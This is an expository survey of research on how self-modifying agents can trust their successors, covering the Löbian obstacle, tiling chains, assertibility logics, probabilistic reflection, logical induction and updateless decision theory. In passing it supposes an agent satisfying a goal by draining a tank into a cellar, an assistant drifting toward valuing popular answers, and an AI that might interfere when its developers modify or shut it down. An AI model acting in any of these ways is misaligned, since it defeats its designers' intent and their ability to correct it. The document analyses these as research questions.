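People who trust T can write that trust into a stronger system. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because each system's new axioms concern the system below it. A chain of three agents could then look like this:

| Agent | Acts on proofs in | Can approve a successor that uses |
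|---|---|---|
| A | T₂ | T₁ or T₀ |
| B | T₁ | T₀ |
| C | T₀ | none of these systems |

C can still control the valve, but it can't approve a copy of itself. Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent that starts with T₇ can rewrite itself only seven times. A larger starting number allows more rewrites, but still a finite number. Mathematicians can extend the numbering with infinite ordinals, but any decreasing sequence of ordinals also ends after finitely many steps.

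Each agent can also prove less than the one before. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. The player eventually wins, whatever the order of the cuts. Peano arithmetic can prove this for monsters of any given height, but it cannot prove the general statement that covers all heights. Adding the axioms that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true gives a stronger system that can. This system proves that Peano arithmetic has a proof for each height, and therefore that the player wins at every height. An agent that switched from the stronger system to Peano arithmetic could no longer prove this.

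### Chains that never run out

To avoid the decline, one can number the systems upward. T₀ has axioms stating that what T₁ proves is true, T₁ has the same axioms about T₂, and so on without end. The simplest version fails. All the systems have the same pattern, so T₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. Since T₀ also has axioms stating that T₁'s theorems are true, it can prove that its own theorems are true, at least those that do not mention the indices. By Löb's theorem, T₀ is then inconsistent.

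Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the chain by making each system's trust in the next conditional. System Tₙ consists of Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, provided that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC. Peano arithmetic can check this condition by calculation for any particular n, but it can't prove that the condition holds for every n, since that would prove ZFC consistent. T₀ can therefore use its axioms about T₁, but it can no longer raise all the indices at once. Every system in the chain is still at least as strong as Peano arithmetic.

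However, an agent using T₀ would falsely believe that ZFC is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes. T₀ can show that if no number coded a contradiction in ZFC, raising the indices would succeed and lead to a contradiction. T₀ therefore proves that some number does code a contradiction in ZFC. The agent would never find this number, but it would be certain that the number exists.

Their other construction, parametric polymorphism, uses a single system with a number, κ, whose value the axioms leave unspecified. Its special axiom states that if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves P, then P is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. The system stays consistent whichever natural number κ is.

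Suppose A and B each act only on a proof that the tank will not overflow for the next κ steps, and B takes over one step from now. Knowing that B has such a proof, A can conclude only that the tank will be safe for κ − 1 steps after B takes over. But if A can also show that the tank is safe until then, it has shown safety for the κ steps it needs. B can approve its own successor in the same way, using the same system.

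As a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains, the agents never discover anything about κ, so no agent can break the chain by discovering that κ is smaller than the number of successors so far. This ignorance also weakens the guarantee, because A can prove in this way only that the tank will be safe for κ steps, not for 1,000. It is unclear what κ would mean to an agent that really believed the axioms. Someone outside the system can reason that κ could be as large as one likes, so the tank will be safe for any number of steps.

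Fallenstein and Soares describe a third chain, which Fallenstein found in 2013, in which every system is sound. Each system proves that the next one is right about a limited class of statements, those of the form "for every number m, …" where a program can check each case. An example is "for every m, the tank has not overflowed by step m". Comparisons between discounted total utilities can also take this form. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the utility of each step is at most 1, everything after the first 50 steps adds at most 10 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.05, to the total. A program can therefore check the comparison up to any given step and allow for the most that later steps could add.

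The restriction leaves out some ordinary goals. For example, "The agent will press the button at some step" does not have the required form, because no finite check can show that it is false.

### The button that nobody presses

An agent that trusts its successors too much may never achieve a goal that has no deadline. In the procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in 2013, an agent wants to press a button but does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again still leads to a press. Either way the button will be pressed, so it concludes that waiting is safe. The same argument is available at every later step, so the agent waits forever.

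Fallenstein and Soares translate this into their model. Pressing the button is worth 1 and is the fallback. Waiting is worth whatever the agent's choice at the next step is worth. If the agent can prove that its later self always chooses something at least as good as the fallback, it can prove that waiting is worth at least 1, so it waits. An agent that uses ZFC cannot prove this about its later self, so it presses the button immediately. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents the paradox for this agent, and any way around the obstacle must avoid reintroducing it.

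A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that the agent's argument has no base case. Each step relies on the next, and the agent doesn't have to press the button at any of them. The argument becomes valid if the universe is finite or the first agent limits the number of delays. With a limit of ten delays, for example, the agent must press the button by the eleventh step, so its earlier selves are right to expect it. The commenter doubts that endless delay could happen in real life.

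A limit of this kind works, but applying it to trust in successors generally brings back the chain of ever weaker systems, because trust has to run out along the chain. Discounting is a less restrictive way to remove this case. If a press one step later is worth only 0.9, the agent can't prove that waiting is as good as pressing now, even if it trusts its later self completely. Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox also arises, in almost the same form, in a system that reasons with probabilities instead of formal proofs.

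### Assertible instead of true

Weaver lets the agent conclude that a sentence is assertible, which is weaker than concluding that it is true. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. Weaver adds assertibility to an ordinary proof system, with rules for using it. One rule, capture, allows the step from P to "P is assertible". The system has no axiom for the opposite step, which Weaver calls release. Such an axiom would imply that all proofs are sound, including any that use the axiom itself.

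Adding release would produce a contradiction, as a sentence L equivalent to "L is not assertible" shows. If L is true, then it is not assertible, but by capture it is assertible, so L must be false. With release, L would be true if it were assertible, so because L is false, it is not assertible. But that is exactly what L states, so L would be both true and false. Without release, the argument stops at the conclusion that L is false. Weaver also has to give up the assumption that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false, because it would allow a similar contradiction.

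The new system can prove that all of its own theorems are assertible. Weaver includes an axiom that each of the basic axioms is assertible. The system can then go through any proof line by line, because if A and A → B are assertible, so is B. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Löb's theorem causes no problem here because the system cannot infer P from "P is assertible".

To make this useful, Weaver changes the rule for action so that a proof that P is assertible permits any action that a proof of P would permit. The machine with the proof-searching helper can now act on the helper's report without checking the proof. The new rule also lets the machine act when it has proved that P is either true or provable, but not which, because P is assertible in both cases. A simpler rule that accepted "P is provable" in place of P would not help here, because the machine has proved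 neither of them separately.

Weaver proves that if the original system is sound, the new one never proves a false statement of arithmetic and never proves that such a statement is assertible. The machine can't prove this itself, so its designers have to believe that the original system is sound and build the rule for action into the machine.

The method works less well for a successor that acts, because a machine handing over control has to approve every judgment its successor might make, whereas with the helper it only has to accept a judgment about a particular sentence. Weaver suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean protecting some parts of its code from change. Program A, for example, could use B to find proofs but keep control of the valve.

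If the second agent must act, Weaver has a solution that resembles parametric polymorphism. Each agent may act if it can prove that the success of the goal is assertible, or assertibly assertible, and so on, for a set number of layers. The first agent requires κ₁ layers, the second κ₂, and each number is one greater than the next, so three agents could use 3, 2 and 1. Approving the second agent adds one layer to κ₂, which gives the κ₁ layers that the first agent requires. An endless chain of agents would need numbers that decrease forever, and ordinary whole numbers cannot do this without falling below zero. The axioms for such a chain are still consistent, because any contradiction would use only finitely many of them. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and thinks the problem, as researchers usually pose it, probably has no standard solution.

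### Giving up an axiom about belief

Löb's theorem also applies if □ means something other than provability. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, reads it as "the agent believes" or "the agent knows". Standard logics of belief and knowledge satisfy the same three conditions. One of these, positive introspection, now means that if an agent believes P, it believes that it believes P. Once the language includes sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", Löb's theorem can be proved in these logics too.

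In these logics, Löb's theorem conflicts with the usual axioms for belief and knowledge. A logic of belief normally has an axiom that the agent does not believe contradictions. This axiom is equivalent to "if the agent believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which the agent believes because it believes every theorem. By Löb's theorem, the agent then believes 0 = 1, which contradicts the axiom. A logic of knowledge normally has an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. Together with Löb's theorem, this implies that the agent knows every sentence, true or false.

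Ahrenbach proposes two logics that he calls Löb-safe. Both give up positive introspection, and they differ in the axiom that replaces it:

- **Reasonable Belief:** the agent believes P only if its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows P.
- **Supported Belief:** the agent believes P only if its knowledge leaves open the possibility that it knows P.

The second axiom is weaker, because an agent believes everything it knows, so whatever its beliefs leave open, its knowledge does too.

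In both logics, an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. This is plausible for people, but odd for a program that can search its own memory. The logics also don't apply to programs like A and B, whose beliefs are the theorems of an ordinary proof system. Provability in such systems satisfies positive introspection, so a designer can't leave it out.

Even without positive introspection, some self-referential sentences lead to contradictions. Both logics keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Consider the sentence "The agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know it. But this conclusion is the sentence itself, which is now a theorem, so by the rule the agent does know it. Philosophers call this contradiction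 the knower paradox. To stay consistent, the new logics would have to exclude the sentence or weaken something else.

### Does the obstacle matter for real AI systems?

Modern AI systems do not usually decide what to do by searching for proofs. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard observes that IBM's Watson, which beat *Jeopardy!* champions, learned to use language mainly by statistically analyzing large collections of text. He expects future systems to learn models of the world that people could neither design nor understand. He also argues that people can't describe their values adequately in rules, so machines should learn those values statistically too. If he is right, there may be no manageable set of axioms from which to prove that a successor will behave well.

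The main reply is that risk accumulates over many changes. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's post announcing the 2013 paper, argues that an AI system should not run a fresh, independent risk of catastrophe each time it modifies itself. If each change carries a one-in-a-thousand risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 changes is about 63 percent. Testing would often miss a fault this rare, because a change that fails once in a thousand uses will pass 100 independent tests in a row about 90 percent of the time. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, the thousandth change is as safe as the first.

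This argument is strongest for reasoning about code. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for describing the physical world, but they think an AI system would probably use it to become very confident that its next version has some property. A computer chip behaves predictably enough for a proof about code to be useful. But the proof can't guarantee that the valve on a real tank will close unless one of its axioms describes the valve correctly.

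Some readers of Yudkowsky's post doubted that the research would help. One commenter guessed that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of future AI, so work on any one was unlikely to matter. The commenter compared Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents to other self-improving systems, such as the Chinese economy or a chess program that adjusts how it scores positions. Yudkowsky replied that a simple model lets researchers state exactly what it cannot do. He added that a method for playing perfect chess with unlimited computing power is far from Deep Blue, but someone who could not describe that method would be too confused about chess to build a practical program.

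The obstacle matters less if designers never let a system change its own way of reasoning. Another commenter imagined an AI system that could change its beliefs but not its methods of thinking and deciding. Such a system could not ruin itself by rewriting those methods badly, though the commenter admitted that the restriction might also keep it from becoming very intelligent. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a later post about tiling research, also favors work that assumes a fixed learning algorithm, because the Löbian obstacle adds so much difficulty. That commenter still considers the obstacle important for systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence.

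Even a system with fixed methods needs some reason to rely on its later self. One reader of Yudkowsky's post points out that a sophisticated agent should look for information because it expects the information to improve its decisions. To expect this, it has to believe that it will respond sensibly to evidence it has not yet seen. That belief need not come from a proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not stop agents that reason with probabilities, though such agents still need a positive argument for trusting their successors.

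### Sound reasoning and the successor's values

Even if A could prove that everything B's system proves is true, it would still not know B's goal. A program that moved the valve only after proving that the tank would overflow could use the same axioms and rules as B, and its reasoning would be equally sound. A therefore has to check separately what B must prove before acting. This check is easy if B has copied A's rule exactly, but much harder if B describes the world in different concepts or has learned its goal from data.

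A sound successor may also do nothing, because it never finds a proof it can act on. Weaver's first agent has to prove that its successor will both reason correctly and act. Fallenstein and Soares give the successor a fallback for when it finds no proof, but the first agent then has to show that the successor's fallback is at least as good as its own.

B can also have the right goal by A's criteria and still do something that neither program's designers wanted. If the designers defined the goal only as keeping the tank from overflowing, B might drain the water into the cellar, with a valid proof for every valve movement.

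## Does reasoning in probabilities let an agent trust its later self?

A program that acts only on proofs needs to be certain that whatever its successor proves is true, and Löb's theorem rules out proving this in general. An agent that reasons in probabilities can act on a claim it considers 95 percent likely, so it may only need to expect that most of what its later self believes will be true. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not carry over to such agents.

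### Where Löb's proof breaks down

In Löb's theorem, □A means that the system proves A. For a probabilistic agent, let □₉₀A mean that it gives A a probability of at least 90 percent, and likewise for other numbers. The three conditions behind the theorem then change slightly:

- Necessitation: if the system proves A, it also proves □ₓA for every x below 100.
- Distribution: doubts add up. If the agent is at least 95 percent sure of A → B and at least 97 percent sure of A, it is at least 92 percent sure of B.
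- Positive introspection: if the agent is at least 91 percent sure of A, it is almost certain that it is at least 90 percent sure of A. The gap between the two numbers can be as small as one likes, but it can't be zero.

Suppose the system proves □₈₀Q → Q for some sentence Q. As in the original proof, we construct a sentence ψ equivalent to □₉₀ψ → Q. If the agent is at least 91 percent sure of ψ, it is almost certain of □₉₀ψ, and together these make it at least 80 percent sure of Q. Q is then true by the supposition. So the system proves □₉₁ψ → Q.

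The next step of the original proof, concluding that ψ is true, fails here. ψ is equivalent to □₉₀ψ → Q, and the line just proved has a stricter condition. An agent that is 90.5 percent sure of ψ meets the condition in ψ but not the stricter one. Starting from 90.001 percent instead of 91 makes the gap between the two conditions smaller but does not close it.

A counterexample shows that no other proof of Löb's theorem can work here. The system proves 0 ≠ 1, so it also proves that it gives 0 ≠ 1 a probability of at least 95 percent. If it can also prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability of at most 5 percent, which refutes □₈₀(0 = 1). An "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the system proves □₈₀(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If Löb's theorem held here, the system would then have to prove 0 = 1, which a consistent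 system can't do.

*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, a later forum post, concludes that there is no Löbian obstacle to probabilistic self-trust. But methods built on Löb's theorem, such as Critch's for getting programs to cooperate, also do not carry over directly to programs that reason in probabilities.

The gap in positive introspection is necessary. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that a minimal theory of probability becomes inconsistent if it includes the principle that an agent that is certain of something is certain of being certain. The proof is a variant of the knower paradox and uses the sentence "The agent is not certain of this sentence". If the agent were certain of this sentence, it would be certain of being certain, and so certain that the sentence is false. The agent can't be certain of both a sentence and its negation, so it is not certain of the sentence.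 This reasoning proves the sentence within the theory, and the agent must be certain of whatever the theory proves, which is a contradiction.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

The counterexample to a probabilistic Löb's theorem assumes that a system can assign sensible probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proved in 2013 that such an assignment exists. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a guide to their paper, begins with a condition that turns out to be too strong. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

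a < P(φ) < b ⇔ P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

Here P(φ) is the probability the system assigns to φ, and P('φ') is how the system refers to that probability in its own sentences. The condition requires the system to be certain that its probability for φ is between a and b exactly when that probability is in fact between them.

No assignment of probabilities meets this condition. Let G be the sentence "The probability of G is less than 1". If P(G) is less than 1, the system is certain of that and therefore of G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, the system is certain that P(G) is less than 1, so by the condition P(G) is less than 1.

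Christiano and his co-authors kept only one direction:

a < P(φ) < b ⇒ P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's 2013 post about the result, illustrates the difference with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If the system gave it 40 percent, it would be certain that its probability was above 30 percent, so the sentence would be false and the system would have to give it 0 percent. If it gave 20 percent, it would be certain that the sentence was true and would have to give it 100 percent. The only stable answer is exactly 30 percent. The system is then certain that its probability lies between 29.99 and 30.01 percent, and within any narrower range that extends to both sides of 30. But it is unsure whether the probability is below 30 percent, and gives that a 30 percent chance.

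The proof that such an assignment exists starts with the set of all coherent probability assignments. An assignment is coherent if it comes from weighting the possible ways of making the system's axioms true, with each sentence's probability equal to the total weight of the ways in which it holds. For any coherent assignment P, there is a list of all the true statements that place P's probabilities between two rational numbers, and some coherent assignments give every statement on that list probability 1. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, guarantees that at least one P gives probability 1 to every statement on its own list.

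The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2013 announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, calls the result a "loophole" in the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define which of its own sentences are true. A language that assigns probabilities to its own sentences can describe those probabilities as precisely as one likes, though not exactly.

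The result has limits that matter to an agent choosing a successor. The system satisfies the one-directional condition for every sentence, but it can't assign probability 1 to the general statement that it does, because that would lead to a contradiction. The proof also doesn't show how to calculate the probabilities. Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone had developed a version that a computer could run and worked out how a self-modifying agent would use it.

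A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* also found that an agent could meet all the conditions and still choose badly. Let G be a sentence that is true if and only if its probability is less than 10 percent, which makes its probability exactly 10 percent. The agent can take option A, which is worth 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, or option B, which is worth 5. Option A looks better, with an expected value of 9. But if the agent is certain that it will choose B, the conditions hardly restrict what it expects would happen if it chose A. It may think that G would probably be true in that case, which makes A worth less than 5, so it chooses B as it expected.

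### Prices on mathematical sentences

Three years later, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described an algorithm that a computer could in principle run, to show how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not had time to settle. Ordinary probability theory would require someone who has never calculated the 87,653rd digit of π to be certain either that it is a 7 or that it isn't.

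Their method treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75 percent. The agent sets a price for each sentence every day and must buy or sell at that price. Meanwhile, a slow program releases theorems. By day n, for example, it might have released every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

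A trader is a strategy for buying and selling these shares. It can use all prices up to and including the current day's, and it must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time needed to compute its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The amounts it trades must also change continuously with the prices. Without this rule, a trader could buy a share at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any price of 50 cents or more. With a sentence like "The price of this sentence is below 50 cents", that trader would profit at any price.

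A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. These gains and losses are calculated by valuing the trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that the released theorems leave open. Suppose the price of 1 + 1 = 2 stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5, and it gains another 50 cents every day from then on. If a trader keeps making larger bets, so that its possible losses also grow without limit, it does not exploit the market, even if it has always won so far.

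An agent is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit its prices. The algorithm achieves this by listing all such traders, giving each a limited budget and combining them into one large trader, with less weight on those further down the list. On day n, it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most $1/2ⁿ, so the trader's total gain stays below $1. Because the trades change continuously with the prices, another fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

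Garrabrant and colleagues derived many properties of good reasoning from this one criterion. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the agent learns to assign a probability of about 10 percent to a distant digit being 7. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the agent learns to expect this of each new output long before it could run the program, even if no general proof exists. It also comes to trust its axioms in a limited way. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the agent on day n assigns a probability to there being no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols, and this probability approaches 1 as n grows. The agent never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent in general.

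### What the agent expects to believe later

A logical inductor also learns to predict its own later probabilities. Its probability for a claim today is close to the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. If it gave a claim 60 percent while expecting to give it 80 percent next month, a trader could buy shares in the claim now and expect to sell them at a profit.

The self-trust theorem concerns cases where the agent supposes that its later self will be confident. Let φₙ be the claim it considers on day n, and P′ its probabilities on some later day, such as day 2n. E is the expected value by its beliefs on day n, and p is a probability such as 0.9. Then:

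E[1(φₙ) · Ind(P′(φₙ) > p)] ≳ p · E[Ind(P′(φₙ) > p)]

The term 1(φₙ) equals 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Ind equals 0 if the later probability is p or less and 1 if it is clearly above p, with a smooth rise in between. The symbol ≳ means that the left side is at least as large as the right side, apart from an error that shrinks to nothing as n grows. Roughly, this amounts to:

P(φ | P′(φ) > p) ≳ p

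If the agent learns only that its later self will assign φ a probability above 90 percent, it should now assign φ a probability of at least 90 percent, however unlikely φ seemed before.

Suppose φ is the claim that a program will keep a simulated water tank from overflowing for a billion steps. The agent currently gives φ a probability of 0.6, and it sees a 0.5 chance that after a month of thought it will give φ more than 0.9. Ignoring the error term, the probability that φ is true and the later self is confident of it must be at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The probability that φ is true and the later self is not confident is then at most 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15. So if the later self is not confident, the probability of φ is at most 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. The agent can therefore plan to use the program only if its later self is confident, without knowing now what it will conclude or why, which is the kind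 of trust the Vingean principle requires.

It also replaces the step that program A could not take in its proof system, from "B proves that b is safe" to "b is safe". The new step gives only a probability, but the agent doesn't have to weaken its beliefs each time it relies on a later self, because the same theorem applies on every later day.

Paradoxical sentences are an exception. Let φ be "My later self will give this sentence less than 50 percent". If the later self gives φ exactly 50 percent, φ is false, so the agent should not adopt that figure. But if the agent learns only that the later probability will be extremely close to 50 percent, it can't tell whether that probability will be below 50 percent, so it gives φ about 50 percent itself. Ind rises smoothly to allow for this, because the theorem would be false with a sharp cutoff.

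### When a later self is not an expert

Philosophers had already debated a similar rule for people. In an earlier paper, "Belief and the Will", Bas van Fraassen argued for a principle that he called Reflection. In symbols, it is usually:

P(A | P′(A) = r) = r

A person who learned that they would later give a claim A a probability of r should give it r now. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs explains this as treating one's future self as an expert. So a person's present probability for A should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later.

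The principle seems reasonable for someone who expects to learn more, but it has many apparent counterexamples. Van Fraassen (1995) remarks that most of his critics' cases resemble the story of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgment. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he did not regard his later self, hearing the song, as an expert.

Suppose a person thinks there is a 1 percent chance that they can fly, and a 50 percent chance that their drink contains a drug that will make them 99 percent sure they can. If there is no drug, their opinion will stay the same. Before they take a sip, Reflection requires them to give flying a probability of 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 50 percent, even though the possible drugging is no evidence that they can fly. Similarly, someone who expects to be brainwashed into believing that a leader is infallible has no reason to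 start believing it early.

One argument for Reflection is that a bookmaker can guarantee that a person who violates it loses money. If the person knows that the drink is drugged, the bookmaker can buy from them, for 1 cent, a ticket that pays $1 if they can fly, then sell it back for 99 cents after the drug takes effect. The person loses 98 cents whether or not they can fly. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Briggs points out that a similar argument supports the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, so anyone who rejects Reflection has to explain why the argument fails for Reflection but not for that rule.

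In the drug case, the sure loss comes from combining a sensible present opinion with a later one that the drug has distorted, so it does not show that the present opinion is wrong. The person could avoid the loss by becoming 99 percent sure today that they can fly, but it would be better not to bet after taking the drug.

The logical induction criterion is a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books, but its self-trust theorem avoids these counterexamples. The later probabilities in the theorem come from the same algorithm as the present ones, after it has received more theorems and had more time to calculate. If a technician overwrites the agent's prices on day 500, or replaces the algorithm with another, the theorem no longer applies to the altered agent's beliefs. An agent can therefore use the theorem to justify relying on what it will learn, but only if its way of learning stays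 the same.

An altered self's judgments may still provide evidence. Suppose an agent thinks that 80 percent of valve movements are safe, and a proposed change would make its successor 95 percent confident in the safety of every safe movement and half of the unsafe ones. The successor would then have that confidence in 90 percent of all movements, made up of the 80 percent that are safe and 10 percent that are unsafe. So when the successor is 95 percent confident, the agent should put the probability of safety at 0.8/0.9, or about 89 percent. To make this correction, the agent needs an independent estimate of the successor's error.

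The theorem also doesn't cover a change of values, because a logical inductor only assigns probabilities and has no utility function. If the assistant came to value popular answers but kept its method of learning, its later estimate of which answers were accurate might still deserve full trust, even though it would no longer aim to give accurate ones.

### Guarantees only in the long run

Even an agent that keeps the same algorithm can't rely on the theorem for a particular decision. The error shrinks toward zero over time, but the theorem doesn't limit its size on day 1,000. One could replace the prices for the first million days with random numbers and still have a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit from a million days of bad prices. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee to an agent that has to accept or refuse an irreversible change during that time.

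No general method can calculate how long to wait, either. Suppose a program could name, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. A second program could then determine whether any sentence is a theorem by searching both for a proof and for a day, after the deadline for some margin, when the price was still too low. One search would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence never approaches $1. But logicians have shown that no program can determine this for every sentence, so the first program cannot exist.

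The algorithm also takes far too much computation to use. It finds each day's prices by trying one set after another until one works, and the combined trader grows more complex every day. Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend it for practical use, and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out exactly but which resembles practical methods that combine the forecasts of many simple models. They hope logical induction will lead to similar methods for reasoning about mathematics and code. For now, there is no obvious way to direct the algorithm to a particular question, so an agent considering a change to itself could not have it work on that change first.

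## When does an agent that maximises expected utility prefer to stay as it is?

A logical inductor has beliefs but no goals, so its self-trust doesn't settle whether an agent acting on such beliefs would want to stay as it is. Abram Demski and colleagues study this question for agents that maximise expected utility. In a comment on *Seeking collaborators*, Demski writes that he has lost interest in using Löb's theorem to approach the question. He would rather show that a system as a whole is safe than have the system prove that each of its actions is safe.

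The paper says that an earlier agent trusts a later one if, given a chance to modify it, the earlier agent does not prefer to do so. By this definition, Ulysses did not trust the self who would hear the Sirens. Trust depends on which modifications are available, since an agent might not want to change any single choice of its later self but still want to replace that self entirely. Tiling is trust between earlier and later versions of the same agent when the available modifications could remove the property in question.

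The definition also applies between different agents. A person trusts an AI system if they would not want to change its decisions, and an AI system trusts its developers if it does not want to interfere when they modify it or shut it down.

### A bet on a coin toss

An agent can fail to trust its later self even if that self has the same goal and knows more. Counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, shows how. Omega, a being that can predict the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. The agent knows these rules.

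Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $10, and an agent that follows either of the two most popular decision theories would refuse. Under causal decision theory the agent judges an action by its effects, and under evidential decision theory by what the action indicates about the world, but in both cases it relies on what it knows when it acts. Before the flip, such an agent would therefore want to change itself into one that pays. The theorem about realistic agents does not cover this case, because in its model what happens never depends on what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

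Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the reason to change. An agent that follows it chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. It calculates expected utility with its prior, the probabilities it had at that stage. After heads, it pays because it still counts the $100 it would have received on tails.

Not everyone accepts that paying is right. One response is that UDT and the other theories do not really disagree, because UDT is about which policy is best and the others are about which action is best. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski rejects this because he sees an agent as a collection of decisions with a common purpose, and he thinks good advice should not set those decisions against each other. But he allows that an agent can consistently refuse to pay if it cares only about the world it is actually in, since how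 the coin landed then helps determine which outcomes matter to it.

### Choosing one response or a whole policy

Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses the response to one observation at a time. A later version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy together:

UDT 1.0: π(o) = argmaxₐ E(u | π(o) = a)

UDT 1.1: π = argmaxᵨ E(u | π = ρ)

π is the agent's own policy, o is an observation, a is an action available after that observation, and ρ is any complete policy. Argmax picks the option with the highest value, and all expected utilities come from the prior. Inside the brackets, π(o) = a stands for the agent's thought "In situation o, I do a".

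A game with two buttons shows the difference between UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1. An experimenter asks the agent to press red or green, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it follows UDT 1.0 and thinks, whichever round it is in, that there is an 80 percent chance of pressing red in the other one. Pressing red is then worth 0.8 × 5 = $4 and pressing green only 0.2 × 10 = $2, so it presses red both times and gets $5. An agent that follows UDT 1.1 compares complete policies, finds that pressing green in both rounds is worth $10, and does so.

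UDT 1.0 goes wrong whenever the agent puts the chance of red in the other round above two thirds. The problem arises only because the agent knows which round it is in. If the rounds looked identical, it would have only one response to choose, and it would choose green.

This agent also has a reason to modify itself. If it could press green in the first round and also fix green as its second-round response, it would expect $10 instead of $4. A theorem showing that UDT 1.0 agents don't modify themselves therefore needs an assumption that excludes situations like this one.

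### Two theorems with strong assumptions

Any such theorem must also assume that the environment is fair, because an unfair one could punish agents for staying the same. Demski and colleagues consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, because it could walk in another direction, but unfair to punish it for the programming language it runs on.

To make this precise, they compare each policy with its effective policy, eff(ρ), which produces the same outward behavior without any self-modification. Suppose a robot plans to rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it will turn left tomorrow. Under the effective policy, it goes through the motions with the soldering iron, changes nothing, and turns left tomorrow by choice. The assumption of Policy Fairness is then:

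If eff(ρ₁) = eff(ρ₂), then E(u | π = ρ₁) = E(u | π = ρ₂).

The theorem for UDT 1.1 is that an agent never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself, because any such policy is worth exactly as much as its effective policy, which includes no self-modification.

The assumption excludes cases like the club that rewarded the chess robot for changing its values. The club is unfair in this sense because it rewards a particular utility function. If it instead predicted the robot's behavior accurately and rewarded that behavior, an updateless robot could keep its values. It would expect 150 games of chess from a policy of playing whatever visitors ask for and 100 from a policy of playing only chess, so it would adopt the first policy and stick to it after receiving its 300 hours.

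Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this theorem. The agent selects its entire policy in a single calculation, so no earlier self has to rely on a later one's judgment. The theorem also does not address the Vingean principle, because the agent works out all its responses in advance.

UDT 1.0 comes closer, because the agent chooses each response while uncertain about the others. The paper's theorem for it keeps Policy Fairness and adds an assumption called Policy Coordination. Let π* be the policy the agent actually has. For every policy ρ:

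If E(u | π = ρ) ≥ E(u | π = π*), then E(u | π(o) = ρ(o)) ≥ E(u | π(o) = π*(o)) for every observation o.

In words, if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must also rate each of that policy's responses, taken alone, at least as highly as its own response. The button game violates this condition because pressing green twice is the better policy, but the agent rates a single press of green at $2 and a single press of red at $4.

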